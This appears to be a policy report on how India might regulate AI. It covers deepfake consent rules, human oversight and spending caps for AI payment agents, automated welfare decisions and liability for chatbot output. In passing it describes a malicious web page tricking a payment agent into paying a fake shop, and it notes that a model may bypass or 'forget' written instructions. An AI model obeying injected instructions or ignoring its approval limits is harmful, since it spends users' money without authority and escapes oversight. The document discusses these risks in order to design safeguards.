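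The MP Shrikant Shinde introduced a Regulation of Deepfake Bill in December 2025 that would require prior consent from the people shown and punish those who make or spread deepfakes maliciously. In August 2026 an MP from the governing BJP planned another bill with penalties for misusing deepfakes, according to Hindustan Times' *BJP MP to propose bills seeking age checks for children* (2026). The MP was probably Baijayant Panda, because the article also mentions parental consent for children under 13, which matches a bill of his that Nadkarni describes.

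These bills show that MPs are interested, but they are unlikely to become law. Parliament last passed a bill from an MP outside the government in 1970.

### What a drafter would have to decide

Protecting everyone is simpler and fairer than protecting only people whose fame has commercial value. It is harder to decide what counts as an imitation. If the rule covers any voice that reminds listeners of Meera, it could restrict another singer who naturally sounds like her, or one of India's many stage mimics. Denmark limits its rule to realistic digital imitations, so it doesn't apply to human impressionists.

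#### The dead

Indian courts have given families little help so far. In 2023 the Delhi High Court held that the actor Sushant Singh Rajput's personality rights had died with him, in a case his father brought to stop a film about the actor's life. By contrast, a 2025 draft published by the Danish parliament, Folketinget, protected performers for 50 years after death, and California protects a dead celebrity's likeness from unauthorised commercial use for 70 years.

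Protecting a person's likeness long after death could let political families in India control how dead leaders are portrayed. Before the 2024 general election, the DMK party in Tamil Nadu used AI videos of its former leader M. Karunanidhi, who died in 2018 and whose son now leads the party. If heirs controlled a dead politician's likeness, the party could make admiring videos while the family blocked a critical documentary that recreated his speeches. A shorter period of protection, limited to adverts and sexual material, would protect most families without giving them that control.

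#### Giving and withdrawing consent

A signature may not show free consent if a young actor has to give a studio "all rights in all media" to get a first role. California deals with this by refusing to enforce some contracts for digital replicas if they lack a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the performer wasn't represented by a lawyer or union. The NO FAKES bill would limit licences granted by living adults to ten years. India's DPDP Act already requires consent to be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, and MeitY could borrow that standard.

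The same Act lets people withdraw consent as easily as they gave it, though what a company did before the withdrawal remains lawful. That works badly for films, because a producer might have to remake half the scenes if an actor withdrew a week before release. A consent rule could let people stop new uses without affecting finished works, and give them a stronger right to withdraw sexual material.

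#### Who has to prove it

The advertiser should have to prove consent in a civil case, because an advertiser that has permission can show it, while Meera cannot easily prove that she never agreed. The DPDP Act already puts this burden on companies. In a criminal prosecution, the state should have to prove that she did not consent, since it normally has to prove its whole case before anyone goes to prison.

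Platforms are less able than advertisers to verify consent. They can't contact everyone who appears in an upload, and a fraudster can forge a consent form as easily as a video. A workable rule would probably require platforms to act when the person shown complains, as they already must for impersonation. The duties of companies that build cloning tools are part of the wider dispute about AI liability.

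A drafter also has to choose between fines, compensation and prison. Denmark relies on the civil courts. Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes*, a law firm's account of one draft, explains that courts could award compensation and order removal but not punish offenders under copyright law's criminal provisions. This avoids jailing people over a bad joke, but the victim would have to bring the case, and the approach would suit Meera much better than the teacher in Nagpur.

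### The free-speech objection

A consent rule would let powerful people block deepfakes that criticise them. A minister, for example, would probably refuse to approve a realistic video mocking his broken promises. The rule would therefore need an exception for satire and criticism, and platforms and courts would have to decide which clips qualified.

The Danish bill shows how hard this is to write. It would allow satire, parody and political or social criticism unless they amount to misinformation that poses serious dangers to others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). Justitia, a Danish think tank, objected to similar wording in an earlier draft because Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation". A parliamentary question in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del* repeated Justitia's concern that the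 wording could create uncertainty about satire and criticism of the powerful. Stampe admits the distinction will be hard to make and wants the courts to make it.

In India the objection also has a constitutional basis. Article 19(2) of the Constitution lets Parliament restrict speech only on listed grounds, including defamation, decency and public order. Privacy is not on the list, although the Supreme Court recognises it as a fundamental right. A law that banned all unauthorised deepfakes, including harmless ones, would invite a challenge. In the United States, a federal judge blocked most of a Californian law against deceptive election deepfakes in October 2024 because it threatened satire and other protected speech.

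The best reply is that a narrow consent rule wouldn't stop anyone from expressing an opinion. A critic of Gadkari could still write an article, draw a cartoon, hire an impressionist or use genuine footage. The critic would lose only the ability to make him appear to say words he never said, and Gadkari has his own free-speech interest in not having others speak for him. Something similar happened to Stampe when someone turned a photograph from her profile into a video of her speaking. B.T. reports that she found this deeply intrusive, even though the video may have ended with a note saying it was satire.

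This reply is convincing for adverts and sexual fakes, where the maker can easily do without the real person's face. It is less convincing for politics, because a good parody often depends on a close resemblance. An Indian law could require consent for adverts and sexual fakes but prohibit a political deepfake only if it was likely to deceive people about what the politician had said or done. A labelled video of a minister singing an apology for potholes would then be lawful without his permission.

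## How could the law limit AI agents in finance and public services?

An Indian law could most easily limit AI agents by restricting particular actions, such as payments above a set amount or decisions to stop someone's benefits. India's national payment system already caps what software can spend from a customer's account. Public services are harder to regulate because a wrong decision can leave a family without food, and because Parliament would first have to decide whether the law binds the government.

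MeitY is reportedly studying how much an agent may do alone and whether it may keep and reuse data after a task. Summaries of the July report, such as Vision IAS's, list these questions without answers. The best guides to what MeitY might choose are India's payment rules and the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), official advice from the Singapore government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

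### Why acting raises different problems from answering

An agent can act before its user notices a mistake, so the law has to address what the user authorised. In a speech published in December 2026, RBI deputy governor Swaminathan J. asked whether a customer who tells an AI assistant to analyse her monthly spending has also allowed it to buy things or move her money. Prokerala's *Protect customers in era of agentic AI, RBI Dy Governor urges banks* (2026) reports that he also asked how a bank could recognise a payment the customer never intended if the agent made it with her genuine credentials.

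Banks' usual defences are designed to detect impostors, but a customer who uses an AI agent has authorised it herself. Sometimes the agent will even have followed her instructions. Seth (2026), in *When AI takes over the daily UPI payments*, imagines an agent that orders a cheaper product than the customer normally buys. If she had told it to save money, she would find it hard to argue that it exceeded its authority.

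An agent's mistakes also affect other people. If it places a wrong order, the merchant may ship the goods before the customer can cancel. IMDA warns that errors can grow from one step to the next. In its example, an agent managing supplies makes up a stock figure, and later steps order far too much or too little. Liability rules determine who pays for such mistakes, but limits on agents can prevent some of the losses.

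### Singapore's framework for AI agents

Singapore launched its framework for AI agents at Davos on 22 January 2026, according to the digital ministry's statement *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). IMDA published version 1.5 in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June. The framework is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them.

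The framework separates an agent's range of actions from its autonomy. The range of actions depends on which tools and systems the agent can use. Autonomy is how freely it decides what steps to take. An agent that plans its own search through a company's files but cannot change them has a lot of autonomy but can do little damage. One that follows a fixed script is more dangerous if it can delete the files. In its reported question, MeitY mentions only autonomy, but limiting the range of actions may often protect people better.

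IMDA's advice has four parts:

- **Assess and limit the risks in advance.** Companies should first ask whether an agent suits the task at all. They should then restrict the tools and data it can reach, and give it an identity so that they can trace what it does.
- **Make people accountable.** Companies should divide responsibilities clearly among their staff and suppliers, and require human approval at important points, such as before irreversible actions.
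- **Use technical controls.** Companies should test whether an agent completes tasks accurately and follows policy, introduce it gradually and keep monitoring it.
- **Help users act responsibly.** Users should know what the agent can do, what data it can see and what remains their own job.

IMDA describes four levels of human oversight. At the strictest, a person approves everything the agent does. At the second, the agent asks for approval before significant steps, such as any payment. At the third, it asks only at critical points, such as a payment above a fixed amount. At the loosest, it works alone, and people can check its actions afterwards.

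IMDA does not recommend the strictest level for everything, because constant supervision becomes impractical when agents do a lot of work. People who approve hundreds of requests also tend to trust the agent and stop reading, a problem known as automation bias. The framework therefore suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond, since someone who approves every request within two seconds is probably not reading them.

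One of the framework's case studies shows how a company might choose between these levels. Dayos, a business software company, scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically check each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem but an engineer must approve the solution. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees. The case study shows that sorting tasks this way is workable, but it gives no error rate, so readers cannot tell how safe it is.

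Singapore's framework for AI agents is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. A Singaporean shop can skip the recommended tests without breaching the framework, but it is still accountable under ordinary law if its agent harms a customer.

### What would change if India made these duties binding

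India's own AI Governance Guidelines are also voluntary. Tech Policy Press' *What It Will Take for India's New AI Governance Guidelines to Work* argues that voluntary commitments need a competitive market, in which careless companies lose customers. It cites a Competition Commission study that found that a few large companies dominate several levels of India's AI industry. If customers have few alternatives, careless companies may not lose business, so a legal duty would give them a reason to be careful.

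Singapore's advice would need rewriting before anyone could enforce it, because a regulator cannot easily punish a company for failing to "consider" something. The table illustrates how an Indian drafter might turn the main recommendations into duties. MeitY has not proposed these versions.

| Singapore's advice | A possible binding duty | What the drafter would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the agent's tools and data | A company may not give an agent access that its task does not require | Who decides what a task requires |
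| Require human approval at important points | An agent may not take certain listed actions without approval | Which actions to list, and what counts as a real review |
| Test the agent and monitor it | A company must keep test results and activity logs for the regulator | What standard the agent must meet |
| Inform users | A company must explain the agent's powers before the user grants access | What the notice must contain, and in which languages |

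Binding duties would also require a regulator to check compliance, with the power to inspect logs and order a company to switch off a dangerous agent. The RBI and SEBI could do this in finance, but a travel agency's booking assistant has no obvious regulator.

Parliament could spare small companies needless cost by applying the duties only to agents that spend money, handle sensitive data or affect someone's access to public services.

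Singapore can revise its framework every few months, and did so in 2026. An Act would be much slower to change, so it would make sense for Parliament to set the duty and leave details such as spending limits to regulators.

Any binding rule should require companies to enforce human approval through the surrounding system where they can, as Singapore's IMDA recommends in its guidance on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. IMDA warns that a model may bypass or "forget" a written instruction, so telling an agent to "always ask before paying" is a much weaker safeguard than a payment app that refuses to send money without the customer's approval.

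### What an agent may keep after a task

Memory makes an agent more useful. An agent that remembers a customer's nut allergy does not have to ask about it with every food order. But IMDA says persistent memory increases the risk when an agent has access to sensitive data, because the agent can store that data from one session to the next.

The DPDP Act addresses part of MeitY's question. Section 8 requires companies to erase personal data once its stated purpose has ended or the person has withdrawn consent, unless another law obliges them to keep it.

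It can be hard to decide when an agent's purpose ends. A request to book an appointment is complete when the clinic confirms the booking, but a request to manage someone's health may never be complete. A company that describes its service broadly enough could argue for keeping a patient's details for years. An AI law could prevent this by treating each task as a separate purpose unless the user chooses otherwise. The agent could then keep a record of a customer's nut allergy if the customer asked it to, but it could not use a diagnosis from a hospital booking to recommend insurance.

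Deleting everything would leave users with no record of their instructions or the agent's actions if the agent spent money they did not mean it to spend. IMDA wants companies to log agents' actions for reasons like this. A drafter could require companies to keep the log for a fixed period but remove private details that nobody needs as evidence. For a hospital booking, the log could show the user's request, the clinic and the time, without the diagnosis. Companies would still have to check their logs, because agents that share information with one another may record sensitive data unintentionally.

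### Agent payments in India

India is already testing AI agents that spend money through the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), the country's instant-payment system. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) operates UPI, which according to Seth processed a record 24.51 billion transactions in August 2026.

In October 2025 NPCI and the payments company Razorpay began a pilot that let people shop through ChatGPT. The online grocer Bigbasket was among the first sellers, and Axis Bank and Airtel Payments Bank were banking partners, according to Deccan Herald's *NPCI, RazorPay roll out pilot for ChatGPT Agentic AI-powered UPI payments*. Another pilot lets a limited group of users order from Zomato, Swiggy and Zepto through Anthropic's Claude without approving each payment, according to The Paypers' *Razorpay and NPCI launch agentic payments on Claude*.

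Private companies have gone further. In June 2026 the payments company Pine Labs launched a system that lets an agent choose, negotiate and pay after a customer authorises it once. *Pine Labs Launches AI Agentic Payment Protocol for Frictionless UPI Transactions* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI, names the digital gold platform Gullak as the system's first user. Gullak's customers can tell an agent to buy gold when the price reaches a target.

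#### How customers delegate payments

The ChatGPT pilot relies on two UPI features, UPI Circle and Reserve Pay, according to Razorpay. UPI Circle lets an account holder authorise someone else to pay from the account. It began in 2024 as a service for people, such as a parent and a student. With partial delegation, the account holder completes each payment with a PIN. With full delegation, the other person can pay alone within set limits, as NPCI's *RBI Governor Launches Key Digital Payment Initiatives at Global Fintech Festival 2024* (2024) explains.

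On 8 October 2025, NPCI extended UPI Circle to software and connected devices. According to Khaitan & Co's *Enabling Agentic Payments on UPI Rails* (2025), the customer must approve the link with two-factor authentication, and the bank must check the identity of both the device and the user before each payment. NPCI restricted the feature to a small group of users at first.

With Reserve Pay, a customer blocks a sum in their account, and a merchant or agent can draw on it several times. Lawrbit's *What's New in UPI* gives the limit. The table compares these features with the e-mandate, the Reserve Bank of India's older arrangement for recurring payments, which the bank updated in *Digital Payments* (2026).

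| Method | Spending limit | Other protection |
|---|---|---|
| UPI Circle for software | ₹5,000 a payment and ₹15,000 a month | Payments to merchants in India only; no more than ₹5,000 in total during the first 24 hours |
| Reserve Pay | ₹10,000, for up to 90 days | The agent can spend only the money set aside |
| E-mandate | ₹15,000 a payment without extra authentication; ₹1 lakh (₹100,000) for insurance premiums, mutual funds and credit card bills | 24 hours' notice of most payments; the customer can refuse a payment or withdraw the mandate |

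#### Why the RBI's rules fit agents poorly

The Reserve Bank of India (2025) requires at least two authentication factors for digital payments within India, such as a PIN and a registered phone. For most online payments, one factor must produce a proof unique to that transaction, such as a one-time code. Banks and payment companies had to comply by 1 April 2026.

The RBI's two-factor rule works well when a customer is holding a phone, but an agent that needs a code for every purchase saves the customer little effort. The RBI exempts some payments from the rule, including recurring payments after the first one and small contactless card payments. Its September 2025 list of exemptions has none specifically for agents. A bank would therefore have to show that an agent's payment passes two suitable checks, fit the payment into an existing exemption or wait for the RBI to add one. If a payment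 breaks the rule, the bank must fully compensate the customer for any resulting loss.

The rules for recurring payments are the nearest existing model for payments by AI agents. They require the bank to tell the customer the merchant, amount and time of each payment a day in advance. This suits an electricity bill, but it works much less well for an agent looking for bargains, because the sale may end or the price of gold may change before the payment goes through.

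NPCI has been developing the Unified Agentic Protocol, a common standard for agents, to deal with these problems. It would let agents register, prove their identity and show that a customer had authorised them. Unnamed sources told Reuters that it would allow small payments without the customer approving each one, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Preparing Framework to Let AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments* (2026). *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network* (Apetrei, 2026) adds that groceries were likely to come first and that the current Reserve Pay limit might change.

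NPCI planned to launch the protocol in Mumbai on 10 September 2026 but postponed it the night before. Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026) cites five unnamed people who said the protocol still needed the RBI's clearance. The remaining concerns included protecting users and deciding what happens when an agent "goes rogue". NPCI did not answer the newspaper's questions.

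Industry seems to want some of the same safeguards. Business Standard's *Agentic payments need clear consent and security rules* (2026) reports that speakers at a banking conference in October said adoption depended on verifying agents' identities and permissions. Swaminathan likewise wants banks to establish what an agent may do, enforce those limits and let customers revoke its authority. The RBI can require much of this under payments law, without waiting for an AI Act.

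### How much protection would spending limits give?

Suppose a customer, Anil, gives an agent access to an account containing ₹80,000, and a malicious web page tricks the agent into paying a fake shop. The table shows the most he could lose in one month if he approves none of the payments and recovers none of the money.

| Limit on the agent | Largest possible loss in a month |
|---|---|
| None | ₹80,000 |
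| Approval for any payment above ₹1,000 | ₹80,000, in 80 payments of ₹1,000 |
| Monthly cap of ₹5,000 | ₹5,000, possibly in one payment |
| Both | ₹5,000, in at least five payments |
| UPI Circle's current limits for one linked agent | ₹15,000, in at least three payments |

The monthly cap reduces the largest possible loss by 94%. The approval rule alone does not reduce that loss if the thief keeps each payment small, but it does stop a single large theft and gives Anil more time to notice a series of small ones.

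If the cap resets on the first of each month, the agent could lose ₹5,000 on 31 January and another ₹5,000 the next day. A cap covering any 30-day period would prevent that. UPI Circle also lets a customer link up to five devices or programs, each with its own ₹15,000 limit. Five linked agents could spend ₹75,000 in a month, nearly everything Anil has. A law or an RBI rule could set one combined limit for all the agents on an account.

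Now suppose the agent works properly. Each month it pays for four grocery orders of ₹800 each, a ₹300 phone recharge and a ₹1,300 electricity bill, a total of ₹4,800. Anil has to approve only the electricity payment. If he lowered the approval threshold to ₹500, he would have to approve five of the six payments and might start approving them without looking.

The cap can also block legitimate purchases. If Anil needs medicine for ₹600, the total would rise to ₹5,400 and the agent would have to stop. He can buy the medicine himself, but a frail customer who relies on the agent may not be able to. A sensible rule would set a low default cap and let customers raise it after an identity check, perhaps with a day's delay so that a fraudster could not raise it and empty the account in the same hour.

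### Automated welfare decisions in Telangana

Spending caps do not help much with public services, where the danger is often that the government wrongly withholds a benefit or service. A case from the southern state of Telangana shows how this can happen, though it involved ordinary automation rather than an AI agent. The state used a system called Samagra Vedika to combine records about residents and identify people who seemed too well off for subsidised food.

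Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, describes a widow in Hyderabad who lost her family's subsidised rice because a system confused her late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner who had a similar name. Officials accepted the result without checking it. Thousands of families lost subsidised food through the system, and to get it back they had to prove they were poor enough to qualify. This number can't be used as an error rate because some of the families may have been ineligible.

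Samagra Vedika did this damage just by matching records, which people then acted on. The case shows that having an official in the process is little protection if the official trusts the computer. Because the system had no autonomy, the case gives no evidence about how often AI agents would make mistakes.

An agent could make such errors faster. It might find the supposed car owner, cancel the ration card, tell the shop and close the file before anyone in the office had seen the name. The law could let an agent tell an applicant that a document is missing or arrange a home visit, but allow only an official to cancel a card, after giving the family notice and a chance to reply. The family should keep receiving food in the meantime, because a later payment cannot replace meals a child has missed.

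Proper review need not be very expensive. If an agent recommended cancelling 2,000 cards a month and officials spent 20 minutes on each, the work would take about 670 hours, or roughly four full-time staff. At 20 seconds each, it would take only 11 hours, but officials would be rubber-stamping the recommendations. Singapore's idea of measuring reviewers' response times would make this easy to detect.

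An article in the legal publication Bar & Bench, *Between Brussels and Washington, can India script its own AI destiny?*, recommends independent audits and human oversight for AI in welfare schemes, policing and credit scoring. In Telangana, an audit of a random sample of cancelled cards could have revealed the confusion over names.

### Should the law bind government bodies?

Pattanaik argues that an AI law should hold the state to the same standard as business. He points out that nearly all of India's present AI rules target online platforms and private companies, and that a single ministry made most of them without a vote in Parliament. In his account of the Telangana case, nobody explained the decision to the widow, and no law required an official to review it.

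That last point may overstate the gap, because Indian courts can already require officials to act fairly. But a family without rice needs an answer sooner than a court can usually give one. Pattanaik's argument is also stronger for government than for many businesses, because someone who dislikes a bank's AI can switch banks, while a poor family can't choose a different state to issue its ration card.

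There is a reasonable case for some exemptions. If police have to explain exactly how an agent detected a fraud ring, other rings may learn how to avoid detection. Intelligence agencies cannot tell a suspected spy that software is reading his records. After a cyclone, officials may need to send relief payments before finishing the tests a bank would have to complete. Governments can also argue that they already answer to voters, auditors and courts, and that new paperwork would delay services people need.

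Indian law has a precedent for broad exemptions for government bodies. Section 17 of the DPDP Act lets the central government exempt chosen state bodies from the whole Act on grounds such as national security and public order. The section also frees government bodies in general from the duty to erase data once its purpose has ended. If an AI law copied this approach, a welfare department's agent could keep details of a family's circumstances long after a private company's agent would have had to delete them.

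Most of the arguments for exemptions concern secrecy or emergencies, and neither applies to routine decisions about food or pensions. Parliament could therefore exempt particular activities, such as an active criminal investigation, instead of whole departments. It could also require each exemption to be written and to expire unless renewed. After a cyclone, the government could pay first and test later, since paying a few families by mistake does less harm than leaving many without money.

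The law would also have to cover state governments. Telangana built Samagra Vedika, so duties that applied only to ministries in Delhi would not have helped the widow. Fines are a poor penalty for any government, because taxpayers pay them. It would be more useful to let an independent body restore a family's benefits immediately and suspend a faulty system until officials repair it.

### Can a law define autonomy?

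The main drafting objection is that "agent" has no agreed definition. IMDA's framework states that there is "no consensus" on one, and that some software agents follow fixed rules without using a language model.

A broad definition of an AI agent could cover a bank's standing order, which moves money every month without new approval. But companies could easily avoid a narrow definition. If the law covered only systems that act without human approval, a company could add an "OK" button at the start of a 40-step task and claim that a person had approved every step.

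Lawmakers can avoid much of this difficulty by regulating what the software does, which doesn't require measuring how independent it is. For example, NPCI's limits on UPI Circle cap each payment by linked software at ₹5,000, whether the software is a sophisticated agent or a refrigerator that reorders milk.

A limit can depend on the type of action, its value or how easily someone can undo it, and each has weaknesses:

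- **Type of action.** The law could forbid an agent to cancel benefits or send money abroad. But some agents can now operate a computer and browser as a person does, so a list of forbidden tools would soon have gaps. A list of forbidden results would last longer.
- **Value.** Amounts are clear and easy for a payment system to check. Companies or thieves can split a large payment into small ones, however, and a ration worth a few hundred rupees may matter more to a family than ₹5,000 does to Anil.
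- **Reversibility.** A rule could let agents make changes that people can easily undo and require approval for the rest. An agent can move a meeting back to its old time, but it cannot make a stranger forget an email. Many purchases fall in between, because a refund may depend on the merchant.

Combining them would deal with most of these weaknesses. For example, an agent could buy returnable goods up to a monthly limit, but it would need approval for non-refundable purchases above a small sum, and it could never cancel a ration card.

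Autonomy would still matter for some duties, such as testing. According to IMDA, the range and reversibility of an agent's actions affect how much harm a mistake would do, while its autonomy affects how likely a mistake is. Two agents with the same ₹5,000 limit can lose the same amount, but the one that plans its own steps is less predictable and needs more testing. Regulators could describe levels of autonomy in testing guidance, where a slightly vague definition would do less damage than in a rule that decides whether a company has broken the law.

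## Who would be liable when an AI system causes harm?

People in India can already sue over harm caused by an AI system, but the law is unclear about which company has to pay. The safe harbour in section 79 of the IT Act suits social networks fairly well but chatbots poorly. For harm such as a lost payment, contract and consumer law matter more than section 79. A new Act could extend safe harbour, hold companies liable for carelessness, hold them liable regardless of fault, or place liability on whichever business uses the AI. The government has not said which it prefers.

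### The conditions in section 79

The text in UNODC's *Base de données sur la législation*, the French edition of a UN legislation database, begins with a broad exemption. An intermediary is not liable for "third party information, data, or communication link" that it hosts or makes available. This applies despite any other law, so it can defeat a defamation claim as well as a claim under the IT Act. To keep the exemption, the intermediary must meet four conditions:

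1. It must play a passive part. Either it only provides access to a system that carries or stores other people's information, or it does not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or change what it contains.
2. It must exercise "due diligence", meaning proper care, and follow the government's guidelines. As AZB & Partners notes, the IT Rules set out what that care involves, which now includes labelling synthetic media.
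3. It must not have conspired in the unlawful act, or aided or induced it.
4. Once it has "actual knowledge" of unlawful material, or the government notifies it, it must remove the material quickly without spoiling the evidence.

Section 79 defines "third party information" as information that an intermediary deals with "in his capacity as an intermediary". The definition is nearly circular and doesn't specify who must have written the information. An AI company could argue that it handles its model's answers as an intermediary, but a court would probably reply that "third party" must mean somebody other than the company.

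#### What counts as actual knowledge

The Supreme Court narrowed the fourth condition in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015). It held that a company has actual knowledge only when it knows of a court order to remove the material or has received a government notice. The notice must stay within the grounds on which the Constitution lets the state restrict speech. In the passage reproduced by CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law, the court reasoned that companies like Google and Facebook receive millions of requests and would find it very difficult to judge which were legitimate. A complaint from the person concerned is not enough to remove the protection. WILMap's *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*, a summary from Stanford's project on intermediary liability, reaches the same conclusion.

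The IT Rules partly avoid this, because the two-hour deadline for impersonation complaints applies without a court order. Meeting that deadline is part of the due diligence condition, so a platform that ignores a complaint may lose safe harbour even if it has no "actual knowledge" in the court's sense. In its unsuccessful Karnataka case, X argued that *Shreya Singhal* allows removals only through a court order or the separate blocking procedure in section 69A of the IT Act, according to SFLC.in's *Analysis of X Corp v Union of India Judgement*.

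### A social network, a chatbot and an image generator

The table applies the conditions to three services. No Indian court appears to have decided how they apply to a chatbot or an image generator, so the columns for those two services are predictions.

| Condition | Social network | Chatbot | Image generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The information comes from a third party | Yes, users write the posts | Doubtful: the user asks, but the model composes the answer | Doubtful: the user describes the picture, but the model makes it |
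| It does not start the transmission or choose the receiver | Mostly, though its algorithms influence who sees a post | Usually, because the user asks for the answer and receives it | Usually, for the same reason |
| It does not select or change the content | Mostly | No, the model chooses the words | No, the model chooses most of the details |
| It takes due care | Possible | Possible, though the labelling rules don't cover pure text | Possible, with filters, labels and provenance markers |
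| It does not aid or induce the unlawful act | Usually | Depends on the request and the safeguards | Depends; a tool advertised for undressing people in photographs would fail |
| It removes unlawful material after an order | It can delete the post | It can delete one answer, but the model may write the same thing tomorrow | It can delete its stored copy and block similar requests |

Even the social network fits imperfectly, since a site that recommends posts does more than provide access. But its users still write the posts. When a chatbot invents a criminal record for a shopkeeper, no user wrote the false claim, so the shopkeeper has no user to sue.

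Falsehoods from a chatbot are also harder to remove. A court can order a platform to take down a post at a specific address, but a chatbot may repeat the falsehood in different words to the next person who asks. To prevent that, the company would have to filter the shopkeeper's name or retrain the model.

How much users contribute to a false statement also varies. A user who tells a chatbot to write a post calling the shopkeeper a thief is mostly responsible for the lie, but a user who only asks who owns the shop and gets the same lie in reply is not. A law that gave safe harbour to every chatbot, or to none, would treat these cases alike.

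A German court has dealt with a case of the second kind. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had falsely linked two publishers to scams, apparently by confusing them with other companies. Glyn Moody writes on Techdirt's *liability* page that the connections did not appear in any of the linked sources. The Regional Court of Munich temporarily barred Google from repeating the claims and held that the summary, unlike a list of search results, was Google's own content. The decision doesn't bind Indian courts, but an Indian judge could follow the same reasoning under section 79, since a company that composes a statement has selected what it contains.

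A platform can be an intermediary without being exempt from liability. Mondaq's *India's AI governance regime* suggests that even an AI credit-scoring platform could be an intermediary, because the statutory definition is so broad. That status would not protect the platform if it calculated someone's score wrongly, because the platform itself produces the score.

The February labelling rules treat at least some image generators as intermediaries. However, the penalty for breaking the rules is loss of safe harbour, which would have little effect on a generator that never had that protection.

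### What the government has said

Manish Tewari, an opposition MP, asked the government whether generative AI services count as intermediaries. He also asked whether it would issue guidelines distinguishing systems that help people find other people's content from systems that generate their own. Jitin Prasada, the junior minister, replied in writing on 29 July 2026. According to *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI, he said both intermediary status and exemption depend on "the nature of the service provided, the functions performed" and the applicable law.

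That describes the law fairly, but it does little to help a company decide whether to launch a chatbot. The reported answer gave no examples and did not promise the guidelines Tewari had asked about. It said only that any new legislation, "if considered necessary", would go through the usual procedures, although Krishnan had announced almost three weeks earlier that drafting would begin.

An unnamed official told Business Standard that AI companies now fall within a "broad omnibus category of internet intermediaries", and that it was "not a fair" argument that they bear no responsibility because they only provide the tool. The quotation appears in AskFuzz, an automated news digest. *AI पर सख्त नियमों की तैयारी!* (Ojha, 2026), in Business Standard's Hindi edition, confirms that safe harbour and AI firms' liability were under review, and adds that companies launching new AI services might have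 to follow a broad risk framework.

The official and the minister described the present law differently. If all AI companies are intermediaries, as the official said, a new Act could take away protection they can currently claim. If their status depends on what each service does, as Prasada said, some of them never had that protection and the Act would only make this clear. Prasada's version is official and fits the wording of section 79 better.

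MeitY's Guidelines recommended in November 2025 that the IT Act be amended to address how it classifies digital businesses, how it divides liability and whether safe harbour extends to AI systems. *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reported in April 2026 that the new AI Governance and Economic Group would argue for one legal framework covering developers of language models and chatbots. Vaishnaw, who chairs the group, said in October that technology companies must take significant responsibility for preventing harm, according to Free Press Journal's *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month*. He could have meant any of several kinds of liability, or no liability beyond the present rules.

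MeitY reportedly commissioned two liability drafts, but neither appears to be public. On 30 October the Data Security Council of India (DSCI), an industry body, released a liability guide for companies that use AI agents. Rediff's *DSCI Releases India-Focused AI Liability Guide For Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the guide applies existing legal doctrines to agents assembled from several suppliers' products and sets out who is responsible for what, without proposing new standards. DSCI calls it a live discussion paper and wants comments from industry.

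The guide may carry some weight, because DSCI has a seat on the expert committee that advises Vaishnaw's group. Nasscom, which represents the software industry, and a hardware manufacturers' association also have seats. AskFuzz's list of members includes no consumer organisation.

### Four ways to assign liability

An extended safe harbour would exempt AI companies that met certain conditions, such as testing their models and acting on complaints. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Reforming India's AI Liability Regime* (2026), a law firm's report, considers a "liability safe harbor" among other reforms. The exemption would give companies certainty. But section 79 works partly because the user who posted the material remains liable. If an AI system makes the mistake and its maker is exempt, the person harmed may have nobody to sue.

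Under negligence law, a company is liable if its failure to take reasonable care caused the harm. This rule is familiar and doesn't punish careful companies. But the victim must find out what went wrong inside someone else's system, which can be very hard.

Strict liability means a company pays for certain harm even if it was careful. India has an especially severe version for hazardous industries. After a gas leak in Delhi, the Supreme Court held in *M.C. Mehta v. Union of India* (1987) that a business engaged in a hazardous activity must compensate everyone it injures, with almost no defences. Few people would call a customer-service chatbot hazardous, so Parliament would have to decide which AI uses should carry strict liability.

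The last option makes the deployer responsible, whoever built the model. SEBI has done this since February 2025. A firm under its rule, such as a stockbroker, is responsible for the output of the AI tools it builds or buys, for the security of investors' data and for obeying the law when it uses them. (SEBI also calls many of these firms "intermediaries", but it means businesses that stand between investors and the market, not the IT Act's intermediaries.)

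SEBI's rule shows that a regulator can make deployers responsible in a few lines, but the same approach may not suit businesses that, unlike the firms SEBI regulates, have no regulator to inspect and fine them.

A law could combine deployer responsibility with negligence and strict liability, because the first determines which company pays and the other two determine when it pays. For example, it could make banks strictly liable for payment errors and everyone else liable for carelessness.

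### A misdirected loan payment

Farida, a hypothetical tailor in Surat, repays an online lender ₹12,000 a month. The lender uses an AI agent, built on a model rented from a developer, to match incoming payments to loans. One month the agent mixes up her loan number with another borrower's and credits her payment to the wrong account. The lender charges her a ₹500 late fee and reports a missed payment. Because of that report, she pays a bank an extra ₹20,000 in interest on her next loan. She has lost ₹32,500 in all.

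#### What she could recover today

Section 79 would not help the lender much, because Farida is complaining about the lender's handling of her account, not about something a third party published. Her loan contract is more useful to her. Because she can show that she paid, she has a good claim to the ₹12,000 and the ₹500 without proving anything about AI. Her claim to the ₹20,000 is less certain. Indian contract law generally limits compensation to losses that arise naturally from a breach or that both sides knew were likely, and the lender could argue that a later bank's interest rate is too remote.

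She has little chance against the developer, because she has no contract with it and India's product liability law was not written for software. The Consumer Protection Act, 2019 describes a product as something in a "gaseous, liquid, or solid state", and its product liability chapter excludes purely economic loss. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' report lists weaknesses in Indian liability law, including the unclear meanings of "product" and "defect" and the difficulty of proving what caused an AI system's error.

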